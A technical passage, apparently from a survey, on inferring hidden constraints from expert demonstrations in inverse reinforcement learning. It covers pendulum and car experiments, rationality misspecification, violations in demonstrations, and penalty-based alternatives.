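With ψ = 0.1, the short path's 20% risk is too high, so the walker must take the long path. This constraint makes each recorded trip on the long path 8.4 times as likely, and ten such trips about 1.7 billion times as likely. With ψ = 0.25, the constraint allows both paths, so it cannot explain why the walker avoids the short one.

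The observer cannot tell from the ten trips whether ψ is 0.1, 0.05 or any other limit below 0.2, because all these limits forbid only the short path. The task's dynamics determine how precisely the observer can learn the limit. If there were a third path with a 7% risk and the walker used it, the observer would know that the limit is at least 0.07.

### Inferring the acceptable risk

A lower limit forbids at least as many actions, so it can never raise F. As with other constraints, the likelihood favours the strictest version that the demonstrations allow. McPherson and colleagues therefore set ψ(x) to the highest risk of entering x that the expert accepted in any recorded step, unless this falls below a minimum value Ψ(x):

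ψ(x) = max{highest recorded P(x | s, a), Ψ(x)}.

The inferred limit depends on the risk of the chosen action under the known dynamics, whether or not the expert ended up in x. If the walker takes the short path once and stays dry, the limit still rises from 0 to 0.2. This is the lowest tolerance consistent with the data, and the expert's true limit could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. A single careless act can therefore raise the inferred limit for the whole data set.

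The minimum value prevents the constraint from leaving a state without any permitted actions. For each state from which some action can lead to x, the observer finds the action with the lowest risk of doing so. Ψ(x) is the highest of these lowest risks:

Ψ(x) = maxₛ minₐ P(x | s, a).

Without this minimum, one strict constraint could rule out every action in much of the environment. If a state has no permitted actions, its V is minus infinity, and so is the value of any action with even a tiny chance of leading there. On a grid where any move might go astray, setting ψ = 0 for one square would forbid every move from the neighbouring squares. Those squares would then have no permitted actions either, and the problem could spread across the grid.

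The formula treats each dangerous state separately, so two constraints can still combine to create a dead end. Suppose a junction has two exits, one with a 20% risk of fire and the other with a 20% risk of flood. Either danger can be avoided by taking the other exit, so both minimum values are zero. Setting both limits to zero would forbid both exits. The observer could prevent this by recalculating the minimum after each new constraint, using only the actions that remain.

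### A test on a slippery grid

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated grid. The agent tried to reach a goal while travelling as short a distance as possible. It could move in eight directions, or stay put after arriving. Each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven directions at random. The researchers generated 100 demonstrations from the noisy-expert model and set ψ = 0.25 for every true and candidate state constraint.

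The first three constraints greatly increased the likelihood of the demonstrations. The first five were true, so by the fifth step the algorithm had found the true constraints within the area that the demonstrations covered. However, it could not detect that it should stop, and the sixth constraint it added was false.

The test gives little evidence of whether the algorithm can infer an expert's tolerance for risk. The researchers supplied the correct value of ψ, which would have been hard to learn on this grid. A move aimed at a neighbouring square has a 90% chance of entering it, while a move aimed elsewhere has only a 0.1/7 chance, or about 1.4%, of entering that square. Any limit from 1.4% to just under 90% would therefore have forbidden the same moves between squares.

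McPherson and colleagues also did not run the deterministic algorithm on the same data, so the test does not show how much the causal model improved the results. Other evidence suggests that a little randomness may not matter much. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added normally distributed noise to the movements of simulated robots and found that constraint-learning methods generally worked well until the noise reached a certain level, such as a scale parameter of 0.1. This fits the calculation for the small gamble, where the trajectory formula was almost right. With moderate noise, the policies from two methods committed fewer violations because the methods learned stricter constraints, though these were not necessarily more accurate.

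Later work applied the causal model to problems where the observer cannot list every candidate constraint. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns a cost function instead of choosing from a list. As Liu and colleagues present the method, it adds a term λ ln φ(s, a) to the reward in the soft Bellman recursion, where φ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair is permitted and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero when φ is near one and grows without limit as φ approaches zero.

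### Experts who dislike risk

Maximum causal entropy corrects the trajectory formula's preference for gambles by assuming that the expert is neutral about risk, but many people are not. McPherson and colleagues suggest that models of how people perceive and weigh risk might describe human experts better, and they leave this to future work.

The difference matters because an observer can mistake caution for a constraint. Suppose an expert dislikes the even gamble so much that it feels like a sure loss of 1. The expert then chooses the safe option 73% of the time, and the probability of ten safe choices in a row is about 4%. An observer who assumes the expert is neutral about risk calculates a probability of 1 in 1,024 and may infer that a constraint forbids the gamble. Recordings with different rewards could help distinguish the two explanations. A cautious expert would accept the gamble if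 the prize grew large enough, but an expert under a chance constraint would still refuse it.

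## Continuous motion turned into a finite table (2021–2022)

The greedy algorithm operates on a table of states and actions, but a moving car or a person standing up passes through a continuum of positions and speeds. Scobee and Sastry could divide the floor into squares for their walking test because they assumed that people move freely. This doesn't work for systems with momentum, which cannot always move to a neighbouring position. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021), Stocking, McPherson and colleagues built a table consistent with the laws of motion and ran the existing algorithm on it. In 2022 they replaced the table with a learned policy and random sampling. Both versions assume deterministic dynamics, so the original formula for eliminated mass still applies.

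### Building the table

Their main example is a pendulum whose state is its angle and angular velocity, and which the agent controls by applying torque at the base. Stocking and colleagues use simulation to find which moves between cells are possible, because a table that allowed moves between any two neighbouring cells would contain impossible trajectories. For example, if the pendulum is swinging quickly to the left, no torque can immediately move it into the next cell to the right.

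1. Choose a range for each state variable and divide the resulting space into cells. For the pendulum, angles run from 0 to 2π and velocities from −6 to 6 radians per second. Ten divisions of each give 100 cells, each about 0.63 radians by 1.2 radians per second.
2. Choose a few fixed values of the control, such as nine torques from −2 to 2.
3. For each cell and action, start a simulation at the centre of the cell and hold the action constant for a fixed time Δt.
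4. Record the cell where the simulation ends, which becomes the next state.
5. Record every candidate constraint that the simulated path violates along the way.
6. Set the reward for the move to the reward rate at the cell's centre multiplied by Δt.

Without the fifth step, the agent could jump over a constraint. For example, at 5.4 radians per second the pendulum turns through about four cells in half a second. A table that recorded only the first and last cells would allow this move even if a cell in between were forbidden.

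The table is still an approximation. A simulation from the centre of a cell may miss a constraint that the pendulum would hit if it started near the cell's edge. The agent also restarts from the centre of a cell at every step, which introduces a rounding error.

The demonstrations do not need to fit the table. They affect the ranking only by ruling out candidates, so the observer just has to sample points along each recorded path and note which candidate regions the path enters.

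The candidate regions can differ from the cells of the table, overlap, or leave parts of the space uncovered. Stocking and colleagues recommend making them equal in size, because maximizing likelihood favours strict constraints and would otherwise favour larger regions. With regions of equal size, differences in eliminated mass mostly reflect where the expert would have gone.

### The pendulum tests

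In the pendulum study, the 100 candidate constraints formed a 10-by-10 grid over angle and velocity. Stocking and colleagues separately tested two true constraints, each exactly matching one candidate. The expert had five seconds to move the pendulum from a random starting state to a random goal state, using as little squared torque as possible. Of 100 pairs of starting and goal states, 65 produced usable demonstrations, and in the others the pendulum could not reach its goal in time.

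The demonstrations tested the method harder than samples from the noisy-expert model would have. A numerical optimiser produced them with a time step of 0.01 seconds, much finer than the table's. The optimiser stopped after ten iterations, and the researchers kept the best of three attempts, so the demonstrations were good but not necessarily optimal.

The researchers varied the table's size from 100 to 1,600 cells. To check the dynamics, they planned action sequences in the table and applied them to the accurately simulated pendulum. Finer tables brought the pendulum closer to its goal, with little further gain above 900 cells. Shorter time steps made the result worse, especially on coarse grids, because the agent made more moves in five seconds and accumulated more rounding errors.

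Constraint inference needed less precision because the table only has to predict which regions an unconstrained expert would visit, and it can do this reasonably well even when individual trajectories are inaccurate. With a suitable time step, tables of every size placed the true constraint among the five most likely candidates after nine demonstrations. Stable performance across different time steps required at least 400 cells, but the number of actions made little difference.

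The 100-cell table performed poorly at Δt = 0.2 seconds because the agent often could not reach a new cell before the step ended. Gravity and torque together can accelerate the pendulum by at most 3 radians per second squared, which changes its velocity by at most 0.6 radians per second in one step. This is only half the height of a velocity cell. Each simulated step starts at the centre of a cell, so the pendulum cannot get past the edge, and its velocity in the table never changes. Smaller cells or a longer time step would solve this.

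Ranking the true constraint in the top five of 100 candidates narrows the search considerably, but up to four false candidates may still rank above it. The demonstrations may also avoid more states than the true constraint forbids, because the simulated expert had a safety controller that took over at the edge of the region from which a violation was inevitable. Qadri and colleagues later proved that this larger region cannot be distinguished from the constraint using safe demonstrations, so neighbouring cells can also look partly forbidden. The study ranked candidates for one constraint at a time and did not test whether the greedy algorithm would stop after finding the right number. The 2021 paper gives a formula for the probability that the top-ranked constraint is real.

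### A model of standing up from a chair

Stocking and colleagues then tried a four-dimensional model of a person getting up from a chair. The model, a telescoping inverted pendulum, treats the body's centre of mass as a point on a rod that can tilt and change length. Its state is the rod's angle and length and how fast each is changing. *Characterizing the limits of human stability during motion* applies the same type of model to real people who were pulled with cables as they stood up.

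The table had 2,500 states, with 10 divisions each for angle and length and 5 for each of the two speeds. Its 15 actions combined five torques with three forces along the rod. Each candidate constraint forbade one of the 100 combinations of angle and length at every speed. After five simulated demonstrations, the two most likely candidates closely matched the true forbidden region, even though that region did not line up with the candidate grid. The calculation took about five minutes on one processor core, and most of it could be done before the demonstrations were available if their starting and goal states were known.

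The intended application was lower back pain, whose cause is often hard to identify. Patients may avoid painful positions or use their pelvis to compensate for another joint that cannot move far enough. Stocking and colleagues proposed inferring such limits from recordings of patients standing up, but they tested the method only in simulation. The model could reveal that a patient avoids a certain position of the centre of mass, but that alone would not show whether the hip, knee or spine was responsible.

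A model with separate joints would need a much larger table. With 10 divisions per variable, three joint angles and their speeds require a million states. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), which studies a different method of constraint inference, simulates a 12-dimensional quadcopter that would require a trillion states at the same resolution.

### Sampling from a learned expert

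Eliminated mass is the probability that an expert unaware of a constraint would violate it, so an observer can estimate it without a table by simulating such an expert and counting violations. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a neural network to act like the noisy expert and sampled trajectories from it.

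If π_θ is the network's distribution over trajectories, training maximises

E[R(ξ) − (1/β) ln π_θ(ξ)].

This is the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness. As in the derivation of the soft Bellman recursion, maximising it minimises the divergence from the noisy expert's distribution, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can do this without calculating Z. These algorithms often draw continuous actions from a normal distribution, which has only one peak. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, the resulting policy tends to use only one side. Stocking and colleagues instead have the network output a separate probability for each of a few fixed actions, so the policy can use both routes. States are continuous in this method, but actions and time steps are still discrete.

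The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of state variables. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate from n samples is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 samples, the probability of an error above 0.02 for any given candidate is below 0.1%. The bound covers only sampling error. If the network imitates the noisy expert badly, more samples will not correct the resulting error.

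Nearly optimal experts cause another problem, which the valley example illustrates. At β = 5, an expert with every route open takes the tunnel or the hill about once in 22,000 trips. Suppose a candidate constraint closes both the bridge and the field. A sample of 10,000 trips would probably contain no trip that obeys it, so the candidate would appear to eliminate all the probability. The observer could not tell it apart from an even stricter one. Stocking and colleagues suggest sampling from a noisier expert with a lower rationality parameter β_s, then correcting for the demonstrator's true value β_d:

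Z_d(C) / Z_s = E[I_C(ξ) exp((β_d − β_s) R(ξ))].

I_C(ξ) is 1 if the sampled trajectory obeys the constraint and 0 otherwise, and Z_s is the noisier expert's partition function without the constraint. Since Z_s is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the lowest result is the most likely constraint. With β_s = 1, about 12% of the valley trips use the tunnel or the hill, which is plenty for an estimate. But in both experiments the researchers ranked candidates by uncorrected sample frequencies, so the experiments do not measure how well the correction works.

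### A pendulum and a model car

The first experiment used the same pendulum and the same two constraints as before. Stocking and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 65 goals and ran each one 10,000 times. Over 200 trials with randomly chosen demonstrations, they compared this new sampling method with the best settings of the table method. The two were about equally accurate for the constraint near the pendulum's hanging position, where the motion is stable. The sampling method did better for the constraint nearer the upright position, where the motion is unstable and a small rounding error in the table can grow by up to about 2.7 times per second close to upright.

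They combined demonstrations by averaging each candidate's violation rates across the tasks, which can rank candidates differently than the likelihood does. Suppose candidate A eliminates 90% of the probability in one task and none in another, while candidate B eliminates 60% in both. B has the higher average, but A makes the two demonstrations 10 times as likely and B only 6.25 times. Multiplying the tasks' likelihood ratios would avoid this problem.

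In the second experiment, a person drove a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car along a track. An obstacle marked on the road blocked part of the right lane, and the algorithm had to infer its position from the driving. The model's four state variables were the car's two position coordinates, heading and speed. The candidates were 28 regions of road, 14 in each lane. Stocking and colleagues chose the reward and β to match how the person drove when ignoring the obstacle. They then sampled 1,000 trajectories and discarded any that left the track or failed to reach the goal.

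They analysed the seven demonstrations separately. Three led to the region that best matched the obstacle, and four led to a neighbouring region because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. So a driver's safety margin can look like part of the constraint.

Combining the demonstrations would probably have corrected this error. The samples fix the ranking in advance, so the neighbouring region must have ranked above the correct one to come first in four runs. In the other three, the car must have driven through the neighbouring region, which ruled it out. An observer using all seven runs would therefore have rejected it and selected the correct region, provided that no run entered the correct region.

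Because the ranking is computed beforehand, the observer only has to check which regions a new demonstration enters. This is fast enough for real-time use, such as when an autonomous car detects the vehicle ahead swerving. But the experiment used complete runs, so it did not test whether the method could identify an obstacle partway through a swerve.

### Learning the constraint as a function

Both methods can find only constraints on their lists. Anwar and colleagues kept the same likelihood in 2021 but replaced the list with a neural network, whose output ζ(s, a) is close to 1 for permitted state-action pairs. Multiplying these values along a trajectory gives ζ(ξ), which replaces the yes-or-no test for whether a trajectory is allowed. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is then the average of ∇ln ζ(ξ) over the demonstrations minus its average over trajectories from the noisy expert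 under the current constraint. Training therefore raises ζ where the real expert goes more often than the model predicts and lowers it where the expert goes less often. As the constraint changes, the algorithm retrains the policy that supplies the comparison trajectories. The method worked for simulated robots with 18 and 113 state variables, too many for a table, although the forbidden region was simply every position with x below −3. The experiments set the randomness bonus to zero, so the policies were not trained to match the noisy expert in the derivation.

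The learned function can in principle take any shape, but it is harder to train and interpret than a ranking of named regions. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) notes that the two halves of the gradient conflict wherever the demonstrations and the learned policy overlap, which slows training and can lead the network to mark safe, demonstrated states as forbidden. According to *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024), researchers had in practice used the approach only for constraints with flat boundaries, like the one at x = −3. Retraining the policy also takes a lot of trial and error, during which the agent may violate the constraint it is trying to learn, as Zhang and colleagues note. Some of the complexity may be unnecessary,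 since *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, 2024) found that a simplified method performed as well as or better than earlier ones on a set of continuous-control benchmarks.

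## How violations and suboptimal behaviour mislead the inference

The greedy algorithm can find the right constraint from an imperfect expert. Suppose the bridge is closed and a traveller with β = 1 makes seven trips across the field, two through the tunnel and one over the hill, roughly as the noisy-expert model predicts. The slower trips help by ruling out constraints on the tunnel and the hill, so the algorithm closes only the bridge. A perfect expert would have crossed the field all ten times, and with a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm would also have closed the tunnel and the hill.

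This works because the traveller errs exactly as the model assumes, with randomness set by β and without ever violating a constraint. Real experts can depart from the model in several ways.

| Departure from the model | Example in the valley | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The expert breaks a constraint | One emergency trip over the closed bridge | The algorithm rejects the true constraint |
| The expert is more erratic than β implies | A tourist who picks routes at random | It bans a good route that the expert missed by chance |
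| The expert treats similar paths as one option | Many parallel footpaths over the hill | It bans an area only because the area contains many paths |
| The expert has a bias, a habit or an unknown cost | A fear of heights | It bans something that the expert merely dislikes |

### One violation outweighs any number of clean trips

A trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability zero under that constraint, and so does any data set that contains it. If the traveller crosses the closed bridge once and takes the field on the other nine trips, the algorithm must discard the true constraint. The best remaining candidate is a ban on the tunnel, which eliminates 0.087 of the probability. Its gain of 0.091 is below the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm returns no constraint.

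If every route were open, as the empty result seems to show, the record would have a probability of only about 1 in 66,000. The divergence between the record and the model is 1.02, ten times the threshold. But the stopping rule depends only on how much the next constraint would improve the fit, so the search ends the same way whether the fit is good or is poor and no candidate can repair it. An observer could catch this failure by checking the final divergence as well.

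Larger data sets protect against false positives but make the algorithm more likely to miss a true constraint. If 1% of an expert's runs break a constraint, the chance that no demonstration breaks it is 90% with ten demonstrations, 37% with a hundred, and almost zero with a thousand. A recording error can have the same effect if it places a path in a neighbouring, forbidden cell.

A single violation misleads the inference more when the candidate constraint is broader. If a walker clips the corner of an obstacle, the algorithm rules out a constraint on that cell but can still find the constraints on the obstacle's other cells. A ban on tolls, however, is ruled out entirely by one payment anywhere. Scobee and Sastry note that the algorithm may then learn a less restrictive set of constraints, such as closing the bridge but leaving the tunnel open.

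Inference of chance constraints fails just as easily, because the riskiest step in the record sets the inferred limit. If the riverbank walker takes the long path nine times and the short one once, the limit permits both paths and so doesn't explain why the walker usually takes the long one. Yet an unconstrained walker with β = 1 would produce such a record only about once in 23 million sets of ten trips.

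### A misjudged rationality parameter

The algorithm can also make the opposite mistake and infer a ban that does not exist when the expert is more erratic than the observer assumes. Suppose all four routes are open and a traveller chooses among them at random, while the observer takes β to be 1. The traveller misses the bridge on three trips in a row with probability 0.75³ ≈ 0.42. The observer calculates this probability as 0.045, and the algorithm infers that the bridge is banned. The table gives the probability that an unconstrained traveller never uses the bridge, for different true values of β.

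| True β | 1 trip | 3 trips | 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.00003 |

After ten trips without the bridge, the observer puts the evidence for a ban at about 30,500 to 1. If the traveller chooses at random, it should be only 18 to 1. More trips do help in this case, because such a traveller will eventually cross the bridge and rule out the false constraint. If the observer underestimates β instead, it infers false bans on slow routes, as in the earlier tunnel example.

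Reward learning is much less sensitive to this error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that two standard models of noisy choice, one of them maximum causal entropy, tolerate any error in the parameter that sets the amount of noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for the other model that the learned reward still ranks policies in the right order despite such an error. The error changes the scale of the reward. An observer who assumes twice the true β infers rewards half as large, which favour the same policies. In constraint inference the reward is fixed, so rescaling cannot compensate for the error, which instead leads to false or missing constraints.

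### Many similar paths

Even with the right β, the noisy-expert model may mispredict people's choices when some of their options are nearly the same. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of one half. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path reduces the left-hand path's probability to a quarter, although the traveller still faces much the same choice between left and right.

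An online experiment tested this prediction with 77 people, each of whom saw one of two versions of a simple grid. In the control version, which had one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. The other version had three similar paths on the right. Assuming people's preferences stayed the same, the noisy-expert model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did, significantly more than predicted (p < 0.05).

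Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories that resemble it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′,

where s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are. Three near-identical paths then share roughly the weight of one. This model predicted that 47.5% would go left, as in the control group, and the observed 41% did not differ significantly from that. With only 37 people in the group, however, the test could not have detected a small effect of the extra paths.

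This matters for constraint inference because eliminated mass adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that a constraint forbids. If the hill in the valley has 21 almost identical footpaths, each taking four hours, the model with β = 1 gives the hill a combined probability of 0.41 and the bridge only 0.39. After ten trips across the field, the algorithm would therefore ban the hill first, even though it is the slowest way to the town. The evidence for this ban would appear to be almost 200 to 1, but it is only 1.4 to 1 if the traveller thinks of the hill as a single route.

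Grids naturally contain many near-copies of the same path. To move six squares right and three up across open ground, an agent needs three diagonal steps and three straight ones, which it can take in 20 different orders, giving 20 paths of equal length. A corridor of that length with only one way through counts as one path, so the model predicts 20 times as much traffic on the open ground. An observer may then infer a ban on open ground that people happen to avoid, and overlook a blocked corridor because the model predicted little traffic there.

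Ziebart and colleagues presented the equal split of probability between equally good paths as an advantage. The split is reasonable if the paths are distinct roads, but less so if they are minor variations on one walk.

Neither model is best in every setting. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues inferred rewards more accurately when they used the model that had generated the data. They also recorded 12 people guiding a robot arm and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative trajectories. In a task that involved keeping a coffee mug away from a laptop, the similarity model gave more consistent results than the standard model for single demonstrations when the samples contained 100 trajectories or fewer. It gave less consistent results when all 12 demonstrations were combined. These tests all concerned rewards, so they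 do not show how much the correction would improve inferred constraints.

### Biases and costs the observer does not know about

Random errors tend to cancel out over many trips, but systematic errors such as short-sightedness do not. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and so sees a nearby reward but not a more distant one. An observer who assumes only ordinary noise in the person's choices infers that the nearby reward is about as valuable as the distant one, or more. If the observer already knows that the distant reward is larger, as constraint inference assumes, the only explanation left is that something blocks the way to it.

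The study compared inference using the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, both on random MDPs and in a driving task. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves, some of which even made the reward easier to infer. The study again concerned rewards, but constraint inference relies on the same model of choice and keeps the reward fixed.

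Penalties that the algorithm doesn't know about have a similar effect. Suppose the bridge is open but the traveller is afraid of heights, so that crossing it feels like four hours instead of one. The traveller then uses the bridge on only 8% of trips, and the probability that ten trips in a row avoid it is 0.42. If that happens, the algorithm, which assumes a reward of −1 for the bridge, wrongly infers that the bridge is closed.

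Over a hundred trips, this traveller will almost certainly cross the bridge at least once. The algorithm treats any crossing as proof that crossing is permitted, so it rules out the constraint. That conclusion is right here but was wrong in the emergency described earlier, and an observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the record alone.

### A corrected reward instead of a constraint

If an unknown penalty can look like a ban, the observer might do better to correct the reward and drop the constraint. A penalty of k on the bridge multiplies its weight by e⁻ᵏ. When all ten trips cross the field, a larger penalty always fits better, and the fit approaches that of a complete ban. When one of the ten trips uses the bridge, the best penalty is k = 2.79, which makes the model predict 10% of traffic there. By likelihood alone, the corrected reward then fits far better than the alternatives,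 giving the record a probability of about 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 66,000 for an open bridge with no penalty and zero for a closed one.

Hugessen and colleagues gave a general argument for this approach in 2024. Many later methods look for a cost c and a weight λ that together make the expert's policy better than any alternative. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy, they solve

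max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π of [J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)].

This takes three nested optimisations. If multiplying an allowed cost by any non-negative number always gives another allowed cost, the weight λ is unnecessary. Fixing λ at 1 cannot raise the maximum, because it only removes options, and cannot lower it, because the search over c already includes λc. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known in advance.

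Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler penalty method on five simulated robots from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with five training runs each. They compared it with the benchmark's version of the neural-network approach of Anwar and colleagues, which uses all three optimisations. Even the simplest version of the penalty method violated the true constraints less often. An improved version, which among other changes discouraged costs on states that the expert had visited, also earned significantly more reward before any violation. Because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms and results varied widely between runs, the researchers do not conclude that the simpler method is always better.

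In 2025, Yue and colleagues confirmed part of the argument for reward corrections. They derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs, and the bound for constraints is larger by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ)². This factor is about 11 at the discount factor of 0.7 used in their grid worlds, and 10,000 at 0.99. The extra samples are used to find which unused actions would have earned more than the expert's own, since only those actions need to be prohibited.

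They object that a new task can outweigh a penalty, as in the grid-world tests described earlier. If someone offers the traveller a bonus worth three hours for crossing the bridge, the penalty of 2.79 no longer deters them, and the model predicts that 69% of trips will use the bridge. No bonus can offset a hard constraint. A gentler version of the grid-world tests used a soft constraint and increased the goal reward in steps of 0.2. The reward correction kept the agent safe up to 1.4 times the original reward and failed from 1.6 upwards, while the learned cost kept it safe up to 2, the highest value tested.

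Yue and colleagues found a similar result with a simulated two-legged robot. They learned a penalty and a cost for the robot, then increased its rewards by 10% and added noise to its observations. The policy with the penalty broke the constraint in the new setting, while the learned cost transferred better.

The two approaches differ less than these results suggest. Hugessen and colleagues had already pointed out that a user can learn the cost as a penalty and still impose it as a constraint in a new task, with a new weight λ to match the new rewards. The size of the original penalty then no longer matters. For a hard constraint, though, the learned cost must be exactly zero wherever the agent is allowed to go, or the user must choose a cut-off below which costs are ignored. Explicit soft constraints can also fail when the environment changes. In an example from Yue and colleagues, simplified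 here by omitting discounting, the limit on expected cost is 0.8, and a forbidden square has a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0.85. Both costs exceed the limit, so a path through the square is ruled out under either. If the move into the square later succeeds only 90% of the time, the true expected cost is 0.9, which is still too high, but the learned one falls to 0.765, so the path is allowed under the learned constraint.

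The case for hard constraints also depends on clean demonstrations. In Yue and colleagues' theory, an action that the expert takes with any positive probability cannot carry extra cost, so even an occasional violation leads to the forbidden action being treated as permissible, as in the likelihood method. They leave suboptimal experts to future work. An observer whose data include violations must therefore choose between a hard constraint that the data contradict and a penalty that fits the data but may fail under a new reward.

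Other methods combine the two kinds of explanation. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers an unknown task reward together with a residual penalty for behaviour that would serve the task but break a constraint. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) assume the reward is known but give each state-action pair a value that mixes expected reward with an assessment of safety. Their method balances caution against following high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps.

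### Violating demonstrations in a benchmark

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how violations in the demonstrations affect constraint inference. In its main example, a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers and can run backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden constraint forbids it from moving back past x = −3. The researchers trained an expert that knew the constraint, then made it take random actions while recording it, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a violation.

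The table shows how four methods performed on this robot with clean demonstrations. All four learn a function instead of choosing from a list of constraints. "Feasible reward" is the reward that a newly trained robot earns before it first breaks the true constraint.

| Method | What it learns | Feasible reward | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MECL | A constraint by maximum likelihood, as in Anwar and colleagues | 3,025 | 40% |
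| GACL | A penalty added directly to the reward | 3,478 | 0% |
| BC2L | A classifier that separates expert from generated behaviour | 870 | 47% |
| VICRL | A probability distribution over constraints | 3,806 | 0% |

As the share of violating trajectories rose, the trained robots broke the constraint more often and earned less feasible reward. The effect was largest for GACL and BC2L. MECL was the most robust of the four, but its performance dropped sharply when the share reached 80%.

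MECL can tolerate violations because ζ, its network's rating of how permissible an action is, can stay above zero. A violation therefore lowers the likelihood of a constraint without ruling it out. In the valley, if only the bridge's value can change, the best ζ is 0.06 when 10% of trips cross the bridge and 0.55 when half do. It reaches 1 at 64%, the share the model expects with no constraint. ζ has the same effect as a penalty of −ln ζ, so the best fit at 10% is again the penalty of 2.79. The comparison with the robot is only rough, since a trajectory there counts as violating even if it breaks the constraint for a single step.

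Hugessen and colleagues repeated the test on the same robot data with their improved penalty method. GACL earned no feasible reward at any of the three levels. MECL and the new method both had violation rates near zero, and the new method earned more feasible reward, though the difference was statistically significant only at 20%. Penalties as such are therefore not why GACL failed. Oddly, MECL did better here with mostly violating demonstrations than in the benchmark with clean ones, where 40% of runs broke the constraint. Differences between training runs may be as large as the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

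The random actions also made the experts worse at their task, so the benchmark does not separate the effect of violations from the effect of poor performance. They probably made the constraint easy to infer despite the violations. A robot that crosses x = −3 by accident still spends much less time there than an unconstrained robot would, and a learning method can detect the difference. But an expert that violates the constraint to earn more reward behaves as the unconstrained model predicts, so each such run looks like evidence that the constraint does not exist.

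## Likelihoods that allow for violations and mixed experts

Scobee and Sastry left open how to learn a constraint that demonstrations usually satisfy but sometimes violate. Later methods change the likelihood so that a violation is evidence against a constraint but does not rule it out.

### A chance of ignoring the rule

The simplest change gives each demonstration a small probability ε of ignoring the constraints altogether. A trajectory's probability is then a mixture,

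P(ξ) = (1 − ε) P_C(ξ) + ε P₀(ξ),

where P_C describes a noisy expert who obeys the constraint C and P₀ describes one who does not know about it.

In the valley, let β = 1 and ε = 0.1, and suppose nine trips cross the field and one crosses the closed bridge. With the bridge constraint, a field trip has probability 0.9 × 0.665 + 0.1 × 0.237 = 0.622, and a bridge trip has probability 0.1 × 0.644 = 0.064. The log-likelihood of the ten trips is −7.0, compared with −13.4 if the bridge is open. The constraint makes these trips about 600 times as likely, but the original method had to discard the constraint.

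The calculation uses little more than the eliminated mass m. Compared with no constraint, each trip that obeys C multiplies the likelihood by (1 − ε)/(1 − m) + ε, and each trip that violates C multiplies it by ε. Here the factors are 2.63 and 0.1, so the constraint explains the trips better than no constraint as long as fewer than about 30% of them violate it.

The observer has to choose ε, but in this example the bridge constraint has the highest likelihood for every ε between about 1 in 11,000 and 1. With less data the choice matters more. After two field trips and one bridge trip, an open bridge has the higher likelihood if ε = 0.1, but a closed one does if ε = 0.3.

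If ε is estimated from the same trips, adding a constraint can never worsen the fit, because at ε = 1 the mixture is the unconstrained model. If five of ten trips used the bridge, the best fit would be a prohibition that travellers ignore 78% of the time. The observer therefore needs outside information about how often people break rules, or a threshold that rejects such weak prohibitions.

Rare violations are also hard to tell from a preference. For the original ten trips, the best ε is 0.155, which gives the same predictions as an open bridge with a penalty of 2.79. The traveller with a fear of heights, who uses the open bridge on 8% of trips, looks like someone who breaks a ban 13% of the time. A change in the reward could separate the two explanations. With the earlier three-hour bonus, the penalty model predicts that 69% of trips use the bridge, but the violation model predicts only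 15%, because most travellers still obey the ban.

The mixture suits experts who ignore a rule for a whole run, including those who do so for gain. It is less suited to a walker who takes care to avoid an obstacle but clips its corner, because it must attribute the entire path to someone who ignored the obstacle.

### Penalties in place of prohibitions

An observer who cannot separate rare violations from dislikes can represent both as penalties. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues did this in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). They subtract an unknown penalty from the known reward:

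R_C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − ω·φ(s, a, s′).

Here φ contains the grid's 92 indicators and ω the penalty on each. The objective is to choose ω so that the demonstrations are as likely as possible:

maximise Σ log P(ξ | R_C) over ω.

The gradient is again a difference in feature counts, so training raises the penalty on anything the expert does less often than the model predicts. In the valley, if only the bridge is penalized, its penalty settles at 2.79, as before.

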